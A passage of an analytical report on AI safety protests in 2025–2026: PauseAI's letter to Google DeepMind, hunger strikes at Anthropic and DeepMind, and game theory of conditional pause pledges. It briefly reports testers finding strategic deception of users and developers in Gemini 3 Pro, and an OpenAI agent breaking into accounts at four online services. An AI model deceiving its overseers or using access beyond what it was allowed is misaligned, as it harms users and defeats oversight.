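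The late model card is not a clear breach either, because Google never agreed to a date. But people who hear that a company will report on its models expect the report around the time they can use the model. If Google meant to take a month or two, it could have said so in Seoul.

The charge under paragraph VIII is stronger, because Google had promised to explain whether governments test its models and could have done so in one sentence. Google might have argued that this paragraph has no deadline either, or that a general account of its testing would satisfy it, but those arguments hardly justify refusing to answer the question.

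### The parliamentarians' letter

At the protest, PauseAI made three demands of Google DeepMind:

1. Treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Publish a specific timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
3. For each release, name the government agencies and independent testers involved and give the exact timing of their tests.

PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their members of Parliament and asked them to sign a letter. PauseAI UK published the *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) on 29 August with the same three demands, word for word. Sixty parliamentarians had signed at publication, and the list later grew to 63.

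The longer list has only 14 MPs, along with 22 members of the House of Lords, including two bishops, and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. But they came from more than ten parties and included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that lets the public find out when the brakes don't work.

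The signatories cited leading researchers' estimates of a 10 percent or greater chance of human extinction from advanced AI, and reminded Hassabis that he had said AGI might arrive within five years. But they asked only for better information about testing. A politician who doubted the extinction estimates could still sign, because a company should keep its promises regardless of that risk.

The protest could be criticised for singling out Google, since other companies had behaved as badly or worse. xAI had not published any safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, the same delay as Google's. Miller, by then the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was concerned about those cases too and had chosen Google because it was close by. That is a reasonable choice for British campaigners, since British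 politicians have more influence over a company with its AI laboratory in London than over one in California. However, it does not show that Google was the least open company.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. In a statement to Nolan (2025) for *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the company said its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body whose role Google had declined to discuss in April. A spokesperson described these checks as part of the development process, which suggests they came before the release.

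Google gave TIME a fuller answer, naming Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its outside testers. It also confirmed that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British government's institute only after the release on 25 March, which was too late for the institute to warn anyone before the launch.

Even this did not clearly breach paragraph I. The commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States, and they call for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google's reply did meet part of PauseAI's third demand by finally naming some of the testers, five months after the release and in response to a reporter's question about the letter.

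### Google's reports after the letter

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published the safety report at the same time, and The Stack quoted the report in its coverage of the launch. This time, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also summarised what outside testers had found in each area of risk, and stated that their findings had informed Google's judgement of whether the model was dangerous. The testers found, for example, that in certain limited circumstances the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception, which meant deceiving users or developers about what it had done.

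But Google attributed these findings only to "third party evaluator(s)". It did name Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and the British institute when it launched Gemini 3, according to TechRound, and named the three companies again in December, when Google DeepMind (2025) announced a closer partnership with the institute. Readers could therefore learn who had tested the model, but not which tester had made each finding. The blogger thezvi complained that without names, nobody could ask the testers to confirm Google's account.

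More detail is clearly possible. One developer's entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers, including the British and American governments' institutes, and what each examined. It also states that the longest continuous access any tester had before release was between two and three weeks.

Despite this improvement, Google released an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think early in 2026 without any safety results, even though its benchmark scores were much higher. According to thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google said its framework did not require a new assessment, but that it had run extra tests and would share them soon. Under the framework, Google reassesses a later version of a model only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google decides whether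 a version qualifies. PauseAI had asked for a timetable covering all future models to remove this discretion.

It is hard to tell how much of the change came from the protest and the letter. Google had promised in April, before either of them, to publish regular reports on dangerous capabilities, and it revised its framework in September for its own reasons. The strongest evidence that the campaign had an effect is that Google named its outside testers when TIME asked about the letter, after declining to discuss outside testing in April. But considerable press criticism had built up by then, and PauseAI was responsible for only some of it.

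### A small demand

Unlike the blockaders and the hunger strikers, PauseAI made demands that Google could have met within weeks, at little cost and without falling behind a competitor. Outsiders could also check whether Google had met them. People could agree with PauseAI without deciding how likely human extinction was or whether blockading an office could prevent it. The group only had to compare what Google had signed with what it had published. That probably helps explain how a small group got 60 politicians to sign its letter, and why Google answered at all.

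The campaign also bears on whether activists have an adequate legal alternative to breaking the law, a question that posed a problem for the necessity defense in California. Lawful pressure obtained some information from a large company within about two months of the protest. This is weak evidence about whether such pressure can achieve larger aims, because a company can give up information much more easily than its main line of research.

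PauseAI wanted "basic accountability" from Google DeepMind for now, though a moratorium remained its "ultimate goal". It did not ask the company to pause or stop pursuing superintelligence. Google could have met all three demands without slowing its development of more capable models. Publishing a report also does not by itself make a model safer.

The small demand is still connected to the large one. In paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Without prompt and detailed reports, nobody outside a company can tell whether it has to stop under that promise. But each company sets its own limits and judges whether a model has crossed them, so even perfect reporting would leave the decision to stop with the company.

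Other activists were unwilling to move so gradually. By early September, two men were on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, asking Hassabis for a conditional pause. PauseAI returned to the larger demand on 28 February 2026. According to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta that day to call on chief executives to publicly support a pause.

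## The hunger strikes outside Anthropic

At the beginning of September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop developing frontier AI regardless of what its competitors did, and the company did not reply publicly. In November 2026, Elliot Callender began a hunger strike at the same door, four days after police arrested Reichstadter and three other people for blocking it.

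### One man at the door

Reichstadter was 45 and had owned a jewellery business in Florida. According to *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025), he put a 20-year career on hold in 2022 to move to San Francisco and warn people about advanced AI. That year he also went on a long hunger strike in Miami over climate change and occupied the bridge in Washington.

He had since faced arrests and criminal charges for blockading OpenAI with Stop AI, and had left the group in August 2025. Blocking an office for long takes several people, but one person can hold a hunger strike without breaking any law.

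Reports differ by a day on when he started. UnHerd says he arrived on 1 September with a folding chair and a chalkboard that read "Hunger Strike Day 1". But a news report summarised in Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* called Tuesday, 9 September, his eighth day, and Zhou, whose photograph of him dates from 10 September, wrote about his ninth. Both counts start on 2 September, the day he delivered a letter to Anthropic, according to Zhou. These two reports are better evidence of his own count because the reporters wrote them during the strike. He may have stopped eating shortly before he began counting days at the door, which would also explain why one outlet credited him with 31 days without food when most accounts give 30. Either way, he finished on 30 September or 1 October.

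The protest was quiet. On the eighth day the reporter found him sitting on a rollator, a wheeled walker with a seat, and drinking from a bottle of water that a construction worker in Anthropic's building had given him. Supporters came by, including Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, whom The San Francisco Standard (2025) photographed talking with him in front of the building. He posted about the fast online and talked to whoever stopped. On the sixteenth day he told an interviewer that many people agreed at once that AI companies were going to end up killing everyone. The people who stopped at his chalkboard were not a representative sample of San Francisco, but he had evidently met little hostility.

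In the same interview, he cited the 1963 children's march in Birmingham, Alabama, as his model for how he thought a small number of people could move a country. By his account, police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren, the arrests changed how Americans saw segregation, and the Civil Rights Act followed. That campaign is an odd precedent for a solitary fast. Birmingham's police turned dogs and fire hoses on the marchers, and pictures of the violence went around the world. Reichstadter fasted alone, and Anthropic did nothing to him that would have produced such pictures. His example suggests that a protest of this kind needs either a great many participants or an opponent who overreacts.

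### What he asked for

Reichstadter set out his demands in two places. One was the letter, addressed to Dario Amodei. As The San Francisco Standard summarised them, he wanted Anthropic to:

1. stop endangering lives by developing AI;
2. use its resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations;
3. have Amodei explain by what right he puts other people's lives at risk.

The other was a statement on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers and advocates write. Wilkins quoted from it early in the fast in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*. Reichstadter addressed the statement to Anthropic's managers, directors and employees rather than Amodei alone. He called on them to stop at once, to work to repair the harm they had already caused, to "do everything in their power to stop the race" to more powerful general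 AI, and to make sure the public understood how urgent and extreme the danger was. He asked everyone else who understood the danger to speak the truth with courage, and wrote, "Let us act as if this emergency is real."

Unlike the letter, Reichstadter's statement covers present harms. He wrote that companies were already using AI to inflict serious harm on society, with worse to come. Even a reader who thought extinction far-fetched could find something in it to support. But he did not say which harms he meant or how Anthropic should repair them, so nobody could have checked whether the company had complied.

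None of Reichstadter's demands depended on what other companies did, and he wanted Anthropic to stop first, even if it stopped alone. Michaël Trazzi, who was fasting in London at the same time, asked for a pause conditional on other companies stopping too. Several reports blurred this difference. Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause* combined the two protests in a line about activists seeking pledges to freeze new models "if peers also stop". midian182 wrote in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices* that both men were calling for a pause in development.

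Reichstadter was asking Anthropic to abandon the work for which investors had just valued it at $183 billion, while OpenAI and Google continued theirs.

Reichstadter's answer to the problem of competitors was that Anthropic should use its resources to get governments to end the race. The idea has some merit, because a leading developer that shut down its own research and then asked Washington and Beijing for a treaty would make a very striking case for one. But its influence would fade. Much of its staff would leave for companies that were still building, and its revenue would fall as customers moved to newer models. Within a year or two it would know less about frontier AI than the companies it was trying to restrain, so the plan works only if governments move quickly.

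Reichstadter's case did not depend on the plan working, though. "None of these companies have a right to do what they're doing," he told Wilkins in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. He and Amodei agreed that there was a danger and disagreed mainly about what follows from it. Amodei defends Anthropic's work by its consequences, but Reichstadter thinks it is wrong to expose people to a risk of death without their consent, even if others are doing the same or worse.

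Amodei could reply that the comparison leaves out the good a careful company does by being there. If Anthropic's presence lowers the total risk, the villagers might want it on the road. But whether it does depends on what the other companies would do without it, and Anthropic estimates that itself while having a great deal of money at stake. So even someone who thinks the argument might be right has good reason to demand an explanation.

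Reichstadter wanted Amodei to explain in person what gave him the right to impose the risk on other people. Amodei could have done so in an afternoon. He had already defended Anthropic's strategy in many interviews and essays, but only on the grounds that it would work.

### Why he chose the company known for safety

Even people who supported Reichstadter thought Anthropic had a better safety record than its rivals, so a more reckless company seemed a more logical target for his hunger strike.

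Protesting at OpenAI was hardly an option for him, however. He had already been arrested there with Stop AI and faced trial for it, and a sympathetic commenter under his statement thought that OpenAI would have had him removed much sooner. The same commenter had argued that Anthropic's staff and chief executive were unusually exposed to moral pressure, and cited as a precedent for the staff the 2024 debate in California's legislature over SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The commenter believed that the main pressure on Anthropic over the bill had come from safety-minded employees and from Amazon, a major investor. If employees had influenced the company's position then, seeing a hunger striker on their way to work might lead them to do so again.

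The commenter also thought that Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting with Anthropic's leaders than with OpenAI's, and that a strike at one company would probably lead to others elsewhere. Reichstadter did not address these points in his statement, but his words suggest a simpler reason for choosing Anthropic. He accused the companies of "consciously endangering" people's lives. Someone who knows that his work may kill others and does it anyway is more to blame than someone who honestly believes it is safe, and Amodei had publicly estimated the danger.

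There are also good arguments against protesting at Anthropic. If activists target the company that speaks most frankly about risk, executives elsewhere may conclude that speaking frankly attracts protests. A company that had dismissed AI risk as science fiction would have given Reichstadter much less to quote, and perhaps escaped his attention. A critic of the fast pointed out on another forum that Anthropic was also less famous than OpenAI in 2025, so a protest there was less likely to reach people who had never thought about AI risk.

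Anthropic was also a poor target for his demands. Its leaders could accept everything Reichstadter believed about the danger and still refuse to stop alone, because they had decided against that when they founded the company. Learning of the danger might have alarmed an executive who had never considered it.

Some of the commenter's predictions came true. Reichstadter continued his protest outside Anthropic for a month, and the strike spread. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) credits him with inspiring Trazzi to begin his own in London within days. The same can't be said of the hoped-for meeting with Anthropic's leaders.

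### Thirty days without an answer

Reichstadter had given a guard in Anthropic's lobby a letter asking to meet Amodei. In mid-September, the San Francisco Standard found that the company had not responded publicly. Anthropic also did not answer reporters' requests for comment, and Particle.news noted that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had immediately replied. "Immediately" often means little more than that the reporter's deadline came first, but Anthropic had a month to respond and could have expressed sympathy without committing itself to anything.

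Amodei publicly repeated his estimate of the danger from AI during the fast, but as far as anyone has reported, he did not discuss it with the hunger striker.

Saying nothing was probably the safest course for Anthropic. A meeting would have shown other activists that a hunger strike gets them one. A public refusal would have needed a reason, and any reason would have raised the question of what right Amodei had to take the risk. Silence could hurt the company only if enough people noticed it. The main coverage came from local papers and technology sites, and Anthropic's business didn't visibly suffer.

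Employees might have noticed the fast more than the public did, and Reichstadter had addressed them directly. Any arguments it caused inside Anthropic did not become public. One researcher, Jacob Coxon, left publicly and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", but he resigned in September 2026, a year after the fast, and nothing connects his decision to it. He then joined a protest outside his old office. His case shows that an appeal to conscience could reach some of Anthropic's staff, as the commenter had argued, but it is not evidence that a hunger strike would.

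Reichstadter never made quite clear what would end his hunger strike. He told Business Insider that he would remain until Anthropic addressed his concerns, and at other times said he would go on until Amodei met him. He stopped after 30 days with none of his demands met. If the opponent simply waits, a hunger striker who has set no limit must either give up, which shows that waiting works, or go on until he suffers permanent harm. Reichstadter continued his campaign after the fast, and in December police arrested him at OpenAI for allegedly defying a judge's order to keep away.

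He returned to Anthropic's headquarters in March 2026 to join a march organised by Trazzi under the name Stop the AI Race. The march started there and went on to the offices of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Futurism reported that Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest yet held in the United States.

### Protest and arrests on the day of the stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering in history. Malen (2026), in *Photos*, put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, about eight times its value during Reichstadter's fast.

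Before a company sells shares in the United States, it has to tell investors about the risks to its business. Anthropic warned in its filing that advanced AI systems might act on their own and "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, treated the warning as part of the sales pitch. It may have been more defensive than that, since lawyers insist on such passages partly to protect a company from being sued later. But because executives are liable for what they tell investors, the warning is also a weightier admission than a remark on a podcast.

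The filing also gave protesters a more specific concern. Earlier in November, Anthropic told investors that it had reached a threshold in its safety policy that calls for precautions against recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process its critics feared most. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, wrote that the company's technology had passed the threshold. Anthropic's wording was more careful. It said it based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

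More than 100 people in rain gear gathered at the Howard Street building. AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) reported around a hundred. According to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), the protesters' worries ranged from a collapse in AI investment to companies using models they can't control to speed up their own research. Coxon was among the protesters. David Krueger, who had spoken on Wynd Kaufmyn's behalf when her trial began, addressed the crowd.

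Around noon, dozens of protesters sat or stood in the doorway, and private security guards failed to persuade them to leave. Police arrived and made arrests at about 2:30 p.m., according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Pho saw at least four people in handcuffs, including Reichstadter, and saw officers drag one away while the remaining crowd chanted "Stop AI!" Police then formed a wall across the entrance. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would each be released with a ticket and a court date. Others had already been arrested outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York that day.

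Anthropic had been able to ignore Reichstadter when he sat near the entrance the year before, but dozens of people in the doorway forced it to respond, and it did so in the same way OpenAI had responded to Stop AI's blockade in February 2025. The protest drew television cameras, but the day's coverage became about the arrests. The listing went ahead. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 on a bad day for technology stocks generally, and nobody has suggested that the protest contributed to the fall.

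Sorgen, who had kept Reichstadter company in 2025, was one of those blocking the entrance. She justified the blockade by saying that Anthropic was closer than any other company to achieving recursive self-improvement. "This is a crime scene," she said. Her reasoning also explains why activists would protest at the most safety-conscious company. By late 2026 Anthropic was a leader in the AI race as well as a critic of it, so the company most likely to listen to activists was now also one of the companies that mattered most.

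Some of the protesters were no longer asking Anthropic for anything. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, thought the next step was for governments to ban companies from developing technology that the companies themselves say endangers everyone's lives. Such a ban is easier to defend than asking one company to stop alone, because it would also bind competitors, at least those in the same country.

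The crowd's main demand, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), was also narrower than Reichstadter's. In principle, a company could give up RSI and keep selling its existing models. But it is hard to say where RSI begins. In June 2026, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, though people were still better at deciding which experiments were worth running. A ban only on systems that design their successors without any human help might come too late to be useful, while a ban on all use of AI in AI research would stop much of the ordinary work at every frontier company. Protesters largely ignored such distinctions in their signs and chants, and Malen heard them call for bans on AI, on Anthropic and on RSI.

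### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

Callender, 22, began his fast on Monday, 23 November 2026. He had demonstrated against both Anthropic and OpenAI in the months before. On his sign, he told Anthropic to stop doing "Really Stupid Idea", a phrase chosen for its initials, RSI.

Some of the first news reports undercounted his strike by two days. On 27 November, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) and TechSpot both reported that he was on his third day, apparently because they relied on an update he had posted on 25 November. Davis correctly reported that same morning that it was his fifth. A photograph from 30 November shows him beside a sign for day eight, which is consistent with Davis's count.

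He published eight conditions and undertook to end the fast if any one of them came true. TechSpot lists them all:

| What would end the fast | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| Every Anthropic product carries a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" | Anthropic |
| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral treaty | Anthropic |
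| Governments ratify a treaty halting further AI research, development and training | Governments |
| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI within the country | Governments |
| He decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition | Callender |
| Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Researchers |
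| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody in particular |
| His health deteriorates past limits he has set for himself | Nobody in particular |

Callender would have accepted the warning alone, but Davis presented the warning, the halt and the lobbying as a set of demands, which makes Callender sound about as uncompromising as Reichstadter. The condition about halting research is close to what Reichstadter had asked for in 2025, but adds a figure for the use of the company's resources. Issuing the warning would have been much easier for Anthropic than meeting that condition.

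Callender specified that the warning should explain instrumental convergence, the idea that certain actions, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being shut down, might be useful to AI systems with very different goals. He also wanted the warning to tell users how far back the debate over extinction goes among researchers, and to point them to an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into accounts at four online services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

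Anthropic could have displayed the warning without slowing its research, and it had already told investors and regulators much the same thing. Callender's demand tested whether it would tell its customers too. Investors have to look for a risk warning in a long legal document, but users would see this one whenever they opened the product. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) reports that Callender wanted to reach about 250 million users. The heading would have matched Anthropic's stated views, but it would also have embarrassed a company that had just listed its shares.

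It is less clear that the warning would have helped much. People get used to warnings on products, and a user who read this one would still have to decide what to do about it. The warning also would not have slowed RSI, which Callender was there to oppose. Oddly, none of the eight conditions was simply that Anthropic stop working on RSI, so stopping that work alone would not have given him a stated reason to end his protest.

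Reichstadter planned to take the demand for a warning to OpenAI next. TechSpot reported that he would do this once Anthropic agreed, while InternetUA reported that he would do it if Anthropic refused. TechSpot's version fits his demand better, because a company that puts a frightening notice on its products while its competitors do not will probably lose customers to them. A promise to press the nearest competitor for the same notice would reduce that disadvantage, and Reichstadter had offered Anthropic nothing comparable.

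The conditions about his health and time made the fast less dangerous but also weakened it as a threat, because Anthropic knew he had a limit, even if he had not told it what the limit was. Still, an open-ended fast had not moved the company in 2025, and a striker who states his limits in advance can stop when he reaches them without appearing beaten. He was frank about the pressure he hoped to apply in the meantime, saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go on for more than 40 days. InternetUA reported, second-hand, that he wanted to avoid such a long protest to spare the company bad publicity, but his own words, quoted by Ferreira, read much more like a warning.

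Sky Parker joined Callender on the second day for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving, 26 November, several supporters sat with him around a table laid with empty plates. Callender said that he had talked with several Anthropic employees, and with people he took to be from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that they had been sympathetic. His account is the only source for these conversations, and the people he met may have sympathized with him without supporting his demands.

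He also asked Californians to call Governor Gavin Newsom's office and push for a special session of the legislature on RSI. This made the fast useful as publicity even if Anthropic ignored it. Reichstadter's statement had asked sympathetic members of the public to speak out, but had not told them whom to call.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment, and it had not replied to reporters in 2025 either. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reported that on 30 November, the eighth day of the fast, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, citing security and alignment. The delay met none of the eight conditions. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported on the morning of 2 December that Callender was still outside the building, on his tenth day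 without food.

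## The hunger strike outside Google DeepMind

Michaël Trazzi began his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in Pancras Square, London, on 5 September 2025, the date given in ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*. Reichstadter had already been fasting in San Francisco for a few days, and Trazzi said he was outside DeepMind to support him. But Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter had. He wanted a public promise from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that would take effect only if the company's competitors also stopped.

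Trazzi was 29 and came from Saint-Cloud, near Paris. He had studied computer science and AI and worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. He then moved into media, running a YouTube channel and a podcast and making a documentary about the California bill SB 1047. In his essay for Business Insider, he said he did not believe current models could directly cause a catastrophe. But he thought AI would more likely than not be able to automate its own research before 2030, and he feared the resulting systems might be far better than any human at engineering viruses.

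Within days, Business Insider had run two articles about him, and he had given three more interviews in 24 hours. He later listed The Verge, The Telegraph, Sky News and Le Monde among the outlets that covered the protest. Before he started, he told an acquaintance that other people might go on hunger strike if he did.

### Seven days and sixteen days

Denys Sheremet, a student, flew in from Amsterdam to join him. Sheremet said at the start that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

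Trazzi ended his fast on Thursday, 11 September, his seventh day. He had fainted, and two doctors had recommended that he stop, according to The San Francisco Standard. Earlier in the strike, he had written that he and the others were relatively safe given how long they had fasted so far, and that medics at nearby King's Cross were willing to help in an emergency. Reichstadter's fast went on for almost three more weeks.

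Sheremet continued without him. Two days later a reporter listened in on a video call in which Reichstadter coached Sheremet on what to take besides water. Reichstadter also told him the biblical story of Sodom, which God agreed to spare if Abraham could find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

Sheremet ended his fast after 16 days, on 23 September according to ThePrint, so he would have started on about 7 September. He had promised to fast for only one to three weeks, so he could stop without breaking his promise. But by announcing that limit, he had also told Google DeepMind that it would have to wait three weeks at most.

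### A fast on YouTube

A fourth man, 24-year-old Samuel Shadrach from Bengaluru, was fasting in India and broadcasting his hunger strike on YouTube. He was on day 13 when ThePrint wrote about him and Reichstadter was on day 23, so he must have started around the time Trazzi stopped. The article confirms that the protest took place, but it relies on Shadrach's word that he consumed only water, electrolytes and magnesium. It also calls him a graduate of both the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and Berkeley, though the only Berkeley course it describes is an AI safety programme.

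Shadrach wanted a binding treaty, above all between the United States and China, to stop the development of superintelligence. He committed to fasting for at least 18 days and said he would not fast to death. He was willing to protest outside an AI company's office if someone solved his visa problems and found him $20,000. Until then, he was fasting where no AI company executives or employees would pass him on their way to work. When a reader asked how such a fast could change anyone's decision, he answered that he also wanted to reach the wider public. So far, his viewers were commenting more on his health than on AI.

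Unlike a promise from Hassabis, a treaty would bind every company in both countries. But the governments that would have to sign it had even less reason to notice Shadrach than Google DeepMind had to notice the two men outside its office.

### What Trazzi and Sheremet asked Hassabis to say

Both men posted open letters online that closely followed Reichstadter's statement. They also made a request that he had not, asking Hassabis to promise publicly that his company would stop developing frontier models "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so".

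If enough company leaders make such statements, Trazzi told Business Insider (*The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes*, 2025), "then you get global coordination around a pause". He wanted Hassabis to be the first to say that he would stop Google's research under certain conditions, so that activists and journalists could ask the other leaders to say the same. He didn't expect Hassabis to stop the research in September 2025.

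The request was easy to understand, and Hassabis could have granted it quickly. This appealed to people who might have stayed away from a general protest against AI. The writer Robin Sloan later joined a march for the same demand, and wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he came because the organisers had an actual objective that somebody could conceivably meet.

The demand was less precise than it looked. In the letters, Trazzi and Sheremet wrote about halting the development of frontier models, but Trazzi told Business Insider he wanted Hassabis to promise not to *release* any more of them if other companies also stopped. A company that stops releasing models can still train them in private and use them to speed up its own research, which is what Trazzi feared most. If every company had promised only to stop releasing models and kept that promise, the public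 would have known less about AI progress and the danger might not have fallen.

The letters also made the promise depend on other companies agreeing to halt, rather than on their actually halting. They did not specify which companies counted as major, whether Chinese companies were included, how long the halt should last, or what would end it. PauseAI (2024) had set an end condition in its own proposal, under which a pause would last until people knew how to build more powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control.

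These gaps would matter a great deal if Hassabis ever had to keep the promise, but they mattered little for a first public statement. He could have filled them in himself, and a long list of definitions would have worked poorly on a protest sign.

### When a conditional promise works

A simple model from game theory shows what the promise could achieve. Suppose there are two frontier companies, A and B, and each can pause or race. The numbers below are invented ratings of how good each outcome is for the two companies, with A's number first. A company gets *x* if it races while its rival pauses.

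| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, *x* |
| A races | *x*, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both companies race, they run a high risk of catastrophe, and each gets a payoff of 1. If both pause, the risk falls and neither falls behind, so each gets 3. A company that pauses alone gets 0, because it loses its customers while its rival keeps creating much the same danger.

First, let *x* be 2. Each company would rather pause with its rival than get ahead of it, perhaps because its leaders think that winning is worth little if the technology kills them. But A still doesn't want to pause alone. If it thinks B will pause with probability *q*, it can expect 3*q* from pausing and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing. Pausing is better only if *q* is greater than one half. Two companies that both want a pause can therefore keep racing indefinitely because each doubts the other.

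In that situation a public promise can help even if nobody enforces it. When B's chief executive says that B will pause if A does, A has reason to raise its estimate of *q*. Once both have made the promise, each can expect the other to keep it, because each would rather pause together than race ahead alone. If A makes the promise and B never responds, A keeps racing and gets the same 1 it would have got anyway. It would have got 0 if it had stopped first, as Reichstadter asked Anthropic to do.

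Now let *x* be 4, so that each company's best outcome is to race while the other pauses. A does better by racing whether B races (1 rather than 0) or pauses (4 rather than 3), and the same is true for B. Both would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but neither can rely on the other's promise to pause, because each would gain by breaking its own. The two chief executives could exchange conditional promises on television and then both keep training new models. A joint pause would hold only if someone detected and punished cheating. In this example, a penalty of more than 1 would be enough if it were certain to be imposed, because racing alone would then be worth less than 3.

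This second case is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies, on the grounds that any company that slowed alone would risk defeat. But a company that slows alone gets 0 in both cases. The two cases differ in whether a company would still want to race after its rivals had stopped. Executives who say they race only because others do imply that they would not want to. In the table's terms, Trazzi was asking Hassabis to say publicly that his *x* was less than 3.

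Some companies may not want even a joint pause. If a chief executive thinks the danger is exaggerated and a pause would mostly delay useful products, he would prefer that every company keep going, and a promise to pause if the others do would not appeal to him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta may be an example. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported his view that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values". Trazzi's condition was that *all* the other major companies agree, so one such company would be enough to prevent the pause.

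Even if no company opposes a pause outright, the condition becomes harder to meet as the number of companies grows. Suppose Google DeepMind has five major rivals, and each would independently honour a pause with a probability of 90 percent. The chance that all five would do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If each probability is 80 percent, the chance falls to 33 percent. If a single racing company is enough to spoil a pause, as in the table, Google DeepMind would want to join in the first case but not the second.

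One possible remedy is to require fewer participants. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which individual researchers would stop working on AI capabilities for some months, but only if enough of their peers at all the frontier companies had also pledged. A few refusals couldn't block the plan. It works better for researchers than for companies, because researchers who stay can't easily do the work of everyone who leaves, while one company that keeps racing can take the others' customers.

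The table also shows A and B as equals, but real companies are not. A joint pause suits the leader best, because the leader stays ahead for as long as the pause lasts while the others stay behind. It was therefore reasonable to start with Google DeepMind, whose models were among the best in 2025, but the companies behind it had less reason to follow.

### Whether the condition could ever be met

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, criticised the hunger strikes online while they were happening. He mostly criticised Reichstadter and the tactic itself, but he also objected to Trazzi's demand. He thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that all the other major companies would agree to halt unless the United States government told them to, so a promise from Hassabis could communicate his position but would never take effect. Samin asked why Trazzi did not urge Hassabis to call on the government to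 stop everyone, perhaps on the condition that China did the same.

Another reader, who was also sceptical of hunger strikes, replied that this was what made the demand clever. The reader argued that Google DeepMind could accept it while giving up little or nothing, because the other companies wouldn't agree, and that acceptance would be a major publicity victory for the campaign. Samin answered that it still would not help, since not everyone would halt.

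Both of them were partly right. If a promise requires no sacrifice, an executive who doesn't intend to pause can make it as easily as one who does, so it reveals little about his sincerity. A refusal would reveal more, because an executive who says he is racing only because of his competitors, but won't promise to stop if they stop, gives people reason to think he has other motives.

The promise could also have been useful without taking effect. Politicians who consider limiting AI expect the industry to fight them, and a company leader who has publicly accepted the idea of a joint halt would find it harder to oppose a law requiring one. One commenter added that if a single chief executive responded, those who stayed silent would look worse. A sceptic doubted that this would make much difference to the silent executives, but conceded that journalists might then put the question to them and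 they could no longer avoid it.

Samin's alternative would have been more informative because it was riskier for the company. The government might do what Hassabis asked, so an executive who only wanted to look responsible would hesitate to ask. That risk also made it less likely that two hunger strikers would persuade him to ask.

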